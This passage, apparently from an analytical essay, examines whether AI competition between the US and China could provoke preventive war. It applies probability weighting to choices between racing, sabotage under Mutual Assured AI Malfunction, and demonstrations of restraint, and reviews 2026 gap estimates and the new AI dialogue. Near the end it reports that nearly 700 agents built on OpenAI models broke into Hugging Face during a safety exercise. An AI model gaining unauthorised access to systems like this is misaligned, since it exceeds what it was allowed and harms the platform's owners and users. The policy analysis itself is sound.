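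The lagging state is subordinated only if four things happen: the rival gets AGI first, the lagging state fails to catch up in time, the lead proves decisive, and the rival uses it to dominate. If each step is 90% likely given the ones before it, subordination is about 66% likely. In the earlier example, leaders preferred war only if they thought decline at least 96% likely. To be that sure of subordination, they would have to think each step about 99% likely.

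Racing with fewer safeguards is harder to classify, because it may add a risk of catastrophe. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed intolerable. But under the weighting formula, a 10% risk counts as about 17%, which should make officials more cautious. Suppose racing brings a 10% chance of catastrophe, a 40% chance of subordination and a 50% chance of no loss, while accepting inferiority means certain subordination. Leaders who weigh the odds accurately would race if catastrophe were less than about 7.7 times as bad as subordination. Leaders who follow the estimated weights would race only if it were less than about 5.1 times as bad.

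This caution disappears if the rival's project creates the same 10% risk. Catastrophe then has the same weight whether the lagging state races or not, so Tan's cancellation still holds and overweighting the risk does not deter the state from racing. Leaders who try to prevent accidents they would cause may ignore accidents they expect to happen anyway.

### How far behind China is

A Chinese leader could see subordination as certain only if he thought China would stay behind in AI. Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models changed several times during 2026, partly because testers measure it in different ways.

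In April the Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its V4 model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a version of it and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, except in mathematics, where it nearly matched them. The center also said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that the center probably has a political agenda, and notes that an independent index from the testing company Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap.

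By July Britain's AI Security Institute was more impressed by Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It put them four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. That estimate came from tests of cyber skills and may not hold for other abilities.

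AI model rankings can change within weeks. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, fell from third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the China specialist Samm Sacks, who called the gap between the US and China "narrow and fragile".

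The gap seemed almost closed in early October. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of LiveBench scores, in which DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. The difference was about 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. Only three of the 15 ranked models were Chinese.

By late November, China appeared to be further behind. On a revised Artificial Analysis index, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, or 28% lower. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that put one leading Chinese model six to seven months behind an American one, and warns that the gap could reach nine months. The apparent change was partly due to tests Artificial Analysis had recently added, on which Chinese models do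 slightly worse, but American companies had also released stronger models.

American restrictions may also explain some of it. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia, and the US government tightened its rules on this. American developers have made it harder to copy their models through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. American security agencies accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale, though several of China's leading labs deny that they owe their progress to it.

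China still has ways to catch up. DeepSeek is moving to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. Gul (2026) points out in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the United States has three leading developers, while China has dozens of strong ones that take turns leading. One company's failure would therefore matter less in China, although a chip shortage could hold back many companies at once.

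None of these estimates implies that China is certain to stay behind permanently. If the lag stays at nine months, Chinese developers would match today's best American models around September 2027. The Americans would have better models by then, but a constant lag is a disaster only if something decisive happens within those nine months.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

Those who expect a decisive advantage often think it would come from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems at an accelerating rate. A lead of a few months could then become a very large one. Some analysts fear that the leader could use superintelligence to find a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or to build an impenetrable missile defence. China's nuclear weapons would then no longer protect it.

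The political scientist James Fearon doubts this. In an essay for RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues summarise, he argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and would be hard for even a superintelligence to overcome. Other analysts think espionage would soon erode any lead. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that a state can protect its nuclear command systems from cyberattack by disconnecting them from outside networks. It also suggests that if AI takes months or years to become superintelligent, China would probably have time to notice and respond, although a breakthrough could take it by surprise.

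Time to respond can make war either less or more likely. It makes subordination less certain, which weakens the case for attacking. But a government that sees a rival pulling ahead over many months also has time to plan an attack. The danger may be greatest when the change is slow enough for the lagging state to notice but too fast for it to believe that it can catch up.

Chinese leaders do not appear to think they face certain subordination. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state's English-language newspaper China Daily, reported the 3% figure as evidence of progress. Such articles are weak evidence of what leaders think in private, because a government has little reason to advertise that it is losing.

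The winner-takes-all view is easier to find in the United States, which is ahead. In 2024 a commission that reports to Congress called for a programme like the wartime atomic bomb project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Americans who believe this would regard losing their lead as a disaster. Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies implies that this belief could make the United States more dangerous if China caught up. The American view could also lead Chinese leaders to see second place as a disaster.

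### Force, faster racing or neither

The certainty effect would push a lagging state towards force if its leaders were convinced that second place meant subordination and had given up hope of catching up. They would also have to believe that an attack could stop the rival's project, and treat the chance of nuclear war as negligible. An attack would appeal to them less if they thought the rival could rebuild within a year or two, because people undervalue partial protection. It would also appeal less if they received an offer that made second place more bearable.

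If the same leaders still thought they had some chance of catching up, the effect would push them to race. Nuclear powers seem more likely to race than to go to war, since a failed research programme does not invite retaliation. Their leaders would be inclined to spend too much on projects with little chance of success. Whether they would also abandon safeguards depends on whether they thought this would increase the overall danger or only change which state caused an accident.

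The certainty effect would not influence leaders who think subordination is possible but not certain, or who have already accepted second place and judge gains and losses from that position. They might still race for the reasons in Tan's model, or attack because they had badly misjudged the odds. On the evidence of December 2026, Chinese leaders have good reason to doubt that subordination is certain. Tighter US chip controls could remove that doubt without changing the military balance, if they convinced Beijing that the gap would never close. But Washington has also allowed some exports of Nvidia's H200, a highly capable AI chip, so Chinese leaders cannot be sure that their supply will keep shrinking.

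## Two proposals for preventing war over AI

A lagging state that sees subordination as certain has a strong motive to gamble. It would choose differently if it had a less dangerous gamble than war, or if subordination looked less certain. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025 that states deter bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the leading state could convince its rivals that it would not use its advantage to destroy them. Neither proposal draws on the probability-weighting experiments, so every use of decision weights below is an inference.

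### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return. If sole control of superintelligence would give a state a decisive strategic advantage, its rivals have a reason to disrupt its AI project before it succeeds. A government that expected such disruption would have less reason to race for dominance and more reason to negotiate limits.

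*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains how this might work. States would threaten sabotage mainly over an "intelligence recursion", the stage at which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They would start with limited disruption and escalate only if the rival continued. They would also keep discussing what each would tolerate, and eventually allow inspections.

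MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence only loosely, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state following MAIM would act before its rival had attacked anyone. Levy classed Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor as preventive. By the same reasoning, an attack on a rival's AI project would also be preventive, though much smaller than a war.

Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objected that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the bid for total dominance deserves that description, and that stopping it is self-defence. Their reply depends on whether a project is a bid for dominance, which a rival would have to judge from outside.

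### Detection and effectiveness

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that a rival could judge in time when to sabotage an AI project. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), he tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence and thinks its biggest weakness is the red line, the development that would trigger sabotage. Automated research is likely to grow gradually out of ordinary programming work, with no obvious step at which to object. Once AI systems were doing all the research, a decisive weapon might follow too quickly for anyone to respond. An earlier red line would be hard to draw because even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do.

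Supporters of MAIM expect the threat of sabotage to lead to inspections, which would make the red line easier to monitor. Abecassis calls this circular because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a breach it cannot detect, and it would need the inspections to detect one.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between a recursion and superintelligence. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice if the power grid failed. A vague line is more dangerous when the two sides may also disagree about what has happened, as they might about a recursion. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability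 Problem* (2025) similarly argues that MAIM depends on states observing each other's progress, and that this is harder than the proposal assumes.

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is fair, but mistakes do more harm when a state's policy is to act on what it sees.

The critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined rival. Abecassis expects it only to cause delays, because developers can return to an earlier version of a model and start again. In tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both without halting either. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a state could rebuild its data centres or move the work elsewhere.

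Hendrycks and Khoja think current projects are much more vulnerable than this suggests, because they need enormous amounts of specialised hardware that is hard to hide or replace. They also think even failed sabotage could be useful, because the rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and would reveal its intentions if it carried on regardless.

Abecassis prefers red lines at an earlier and more visible stage, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. States could monitor these more easily, but they would have to give up or delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

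### Escalation

Sabotage could also start the war it is supposed to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war, in which case their threat of sabotage would not be credible.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) suggests that leaders might instead see a limited attack as a way around this danger. Both sides would want to avoid nuclear war, so an attacker could hope to keep the conflict small. Leaders might be more likely to attack if they could do so without nuclear weapons, because such an attack would seem less likely to provoke full-scale retaliation.

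These arguments differ over how leaders would treat a small chance of catastrophe. In Wildeford and Delaney's argument, leaders take it seriously and hold back, while in Katzke and Futerman's, they think they can contain the risk. As in the earlier nuclear crises, nobody knows which kind of leader would be in charge.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that some escalation is unavoidable if states race for superintelligence without cooperating. They think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. If so, a leading state that made its projects invulnerable to sabotage could make war more likely.

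They also argue that MAIM can deter a project even if nobody can tell who sabotaged it. Fear of losing the project can deter a government in this way, but the argument fits badly with their plan to use early, limited sabotage as a warning, because a government that blames a fault in its own equipment won't know it has been warned.

### Why sabotage might tempt a state that refuses war

The earlier example can show how leaders with the estimated decision weights would see sabotage. Subordination is a certain loss of 80. Suppose a sabotage campaign has a 10% chance of removing the danger without loss. If it fails, the state is subordinated and also suffers retaliation, for a total loss of 90. In one case in 500, the campaign leads to nuclear ruin, a loss of 1,000.

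Sabotage has an expected loss of about 83, slightly worse than accepting subordination. Leaders who felt losses along Tversky and Kahneman's value curve but weighed the odds accurately would also reject sabotage, because it would count as a loss of 48.0 and subordination as a loss of 47.3. With the estimated probability weights, sabotage counts as a loss of 45.8, so they would choose it. They would still refuse a war with a 1% chance of ruin, which counts as a loss of 56.3.

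Much of the difference comes from the smaller chance of ruin. If the formula holds for chances this small, a one-in-500 chance has a weight of about 1.3%, which is far above the true 0.2% but only a third of the weight of a 1% chance. If the leaders ignored the nuclear risk, sabotage would count as a loss of only 40.6. They might find this easy to do if earlier sabotage had not led to serious retaliation.

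The threat might also deter the leading state less than its supporters hope. Rehman and his colleagues point out that a state that halts its AI programme loses it, much as it would if a rival destroyed it. Suppose the leading state's government sees halting as a sure loss and continuing as a 90% chance of losing the programme to sabotage. Under the weights, 90% counts as about 77%, so the government would rather continue. To deter it, sabotage would have to do about a third more damage than halting. If the government weighed the odds accurately, about 13% more would be enough.

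Abecassis thinks a high chance of losing a large investment could deter leaders who dislike risk. This is more likely to work if they see superintelligence as a potential gain, because loss aversion would then discourage them from staking the investment on a project that will probably fail. Leaders who see the project as the only way to avoid subordination would be harder to stop, and they are the ones MAIM most needs to deter.

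### Evidence that a leader would hold back

Restraint has a more limited aim than stopping a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would not "trample" its adversaries, meaning threaten their survival as states, even if it could easily do so. They focus on the United States because they think it could acquire powerful AI well before anyone else. They leave open whether a decisive advantage is technically possible, but fear of one could be enough to provoke an attack.

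They see restraint as a trade, not a favour to China or Russia. The United States would give up its freedom to trample them, and in return would lower the risk of a very damaging war. It made similar choices in the Cold War, when it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than the ability to win. The choice resembles buying insurance. A government that exaggerated a small chance of attack might give up too much in exchange for safety, and one that neglected the chance would see no reason to give up anything.

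Patell and Guest begin with measures the United States could take soon. Officials could talk regularly with their Chinese counterparts, although private assurances are easy to give and so are weak evidence of intent. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their AI systems should behave. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, including a covert one, and get fuller reports on secret weapons programmes. A president who broke those assurances would then face more opposition at home. Patell and Guest expect no single measure to be enough, but think several together might be.

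Their more speculative ideas would make it costly or impossible to break the promise:

- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, knowing that its host could seize or destroy them if it attacked a rival.
- It could build weapons that work only after an enemy has attacked.
- It could arrange for important assets, such as the power supply of military data centres, to shut down automatically if it struck first.

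Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to such measures today, and they are not sure that it should. An enemy might trick a defensive weapon into staying locked during an attack, or fake the evidence that triggers a shutdown. A government with overwhelming power might take its chips back.

AI systems that refused to help with trampling would be an even stronger guarantee. But developers don't know how to make a system refuse reliably, and a rival would also have to be sure that no secret system existed. Even a system that did refuse reliably could help invent technologies that the military later used for conquest, or help design a successor without the restriction.

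### Promises that a later government could break

A rival has two reasons to distrust any promise of restraint by the United States. First, the United States would be far more powerful when the time came to keep the promise, so a penalty that seems large today might seem trivial then. Second, its intentions could change, because elections bring in new leaders and existing leaders may change their minds once dominance is within reach.

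Patell and Guest use a simple game to show how large the penalty must be. The leading state may be restrained or aggressive, and its rival cannot tell which. Suppose an aggressive government values dominance at 500 and would face a penalty of 100 for breaking its promise. It will make the promise to avoid being attacked, then break it once it has the advantage. If the penalty is at least 500, neither kind of government would gain by breaking its promise, so the rival can feel safe without knowing which kind it faces.

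Money spent now to show good faith does not have this effect. An aggressive government gains more than a restrained one does from not being attacked, so it will spend at least as much. Once it has a decisive advantage, the money is already spent whether or not it attacks. Concern for its reputation may not restrain it either, because voters might forgive a broken promise that benefited their country, and other states could do little to punish the government.

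In the game, the rival expects the United States to gain the advantage and would rather fight than be trampled. Patell and Guest think that restraint would be very difficult to demonstrate under those conditions, but that real adversaries would be less sure. They might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would trample them if it did. They might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise would only have to last until then.

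Hendrycks and Khoja are more pessimistic and say that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. But even an unreliable promise can make a rival less certain of subordination. Suppose four successive American governments must keep the promise, and each is 80% likely to do so if the one before did. The chance that all four keep it is only about 41%. Yet a rival that had regarded subordination as certain would now think it about 59% likely, and under the formula the weight it gives subordination would fall from 100% to about 51%.

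This works only if the rival's leaders take the doubt seriously. Military planners often judge an enemy by what it could do, so they may assume that the United States will do whatever a decisive advantage allows. That would resemble the pseudocertainty effect, in which people treat an outcome as certain when it is certain only if some condition is met. A single hostile speech by an American leader could then undo years of reassurance.

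### How much reassurance would matter

The table extends the sabotage example to leaders who are not certain that subordination will follow. If sabotage fails, the state still loses 10 to retaliation, even if its rival would never have used its lead.

| Response | Subordination certain | 90% likely | 66% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept second place | 47.3 | 36.6 | 26.3 |
| Sabotage, overweighting the nuclear risk | 45.8 | 41.5 | 34.0 |
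| Sabotage, ignoring the nuclear risk | 40.6 | 36.3 | 28.8 |

Leaders who overweight the nuclear risk give up sabotage as soon as they have a little doubt that they would be subordinated. Those who ignore the risk still slightly prefer sabotage when subordination is 90% likely, and accept second place only when the probability falls below about 88%. A government that has stopped worrying about escalation therefore needs considerably more reassurance to accept second place.

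As in the earlier choice between decline and war, reducing the probability of subordination from 100% to 90% should matter far more than reducing it from 60% to 50%. This partly qualifies Patell and Guest's argument that restraint is easier to demonstrate to an uncertain adversary. Such an adversary needs less reassurance, but each further measure would also have less effect on it. If China already doubts that it faces subordination, as the evidence suggests, American promises might change its calculations only slightly. They might be more valuable as protection in case that doubt later disappears.

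A rival may also place little value on a guarantee that halves a small remaining risk, much as students undervalued insurance that paid only half the time. Under the formula, lowering the chance of subordination from 10% to 5% reduces its weight by about six points, while removing the last 5% reduces it by about eleven. If the United States introduced its measures one after another, a rival that began by expecting certain subordination might value the early ones highly and the later ones much less. It might value a complete guarantee highly again, but nobody yet knows how to give one.

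Reassurance can also backfire. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI weapons could suggest that such weapons were coming. Suppose China's leaders put the chance of a decisive American advantage at 60%, and the chance that the United States would use it against them at 90%. They would then put the chance of subordination at 54%. An elaborate American promise might persuade them that the United States was 90% likely to get the advantage but only 70% likely to use it, which would raise their estimate of subordination to 63%. The United States might avoid this by making its promises early, before they look like a response to a breakthrough.

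Both sides could make such promises, although Patell and Guest focus on the United States. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a critic of MAIM, recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Under mutual restraint, China might also have to reassure the United States, which would matter more if China came close to taking the lead.

### What the United States and China have agreed

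The two governments have agreed to much less than either proposal asks for. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced regular talks on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ mainly in what they call the talks. The White House used "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with President Trump's preferred term, and China's State Council used "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both said the talks were for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and that the next exchange would take place by or in November.

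According to the Greek outlet InfoCom, the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the two sides would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo said that each government would first need a way to make its own companies report serious incidents.

Triolo thinks a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models have already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If something similar happened to a Chinese laboratory, China might mistake it for sabotage. A prompt warning could prevent retaliation for an accident, although a state that had committed sabotage could also claim it was an accident.

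The channel does little to make subordination less likely, because neither government has promised to limit its AI development or how it would use a lead. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) contrasts this with the more measured tone of President Xi Jinping, who called on both countries to manage their rivalry and keep AI under human control. Chris McGuire, a former American official whom VOA quotes, thought the modest results might be close to the most that current relations allow, and that China was close enough to the United States to believe it could catch up. That belief makes cooperation harder, but it gives China a reason to doubt that subordination is certain.

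On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said in a speech that work on the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. Understanding each other's tests might later make it easier for their experts to verify promises about what a system could do. But the more stable form of MAIM and the strongest guarantees of restraint would both require letting a rival inspect the systems themselves, which demands far more openness than sharing testing methods.
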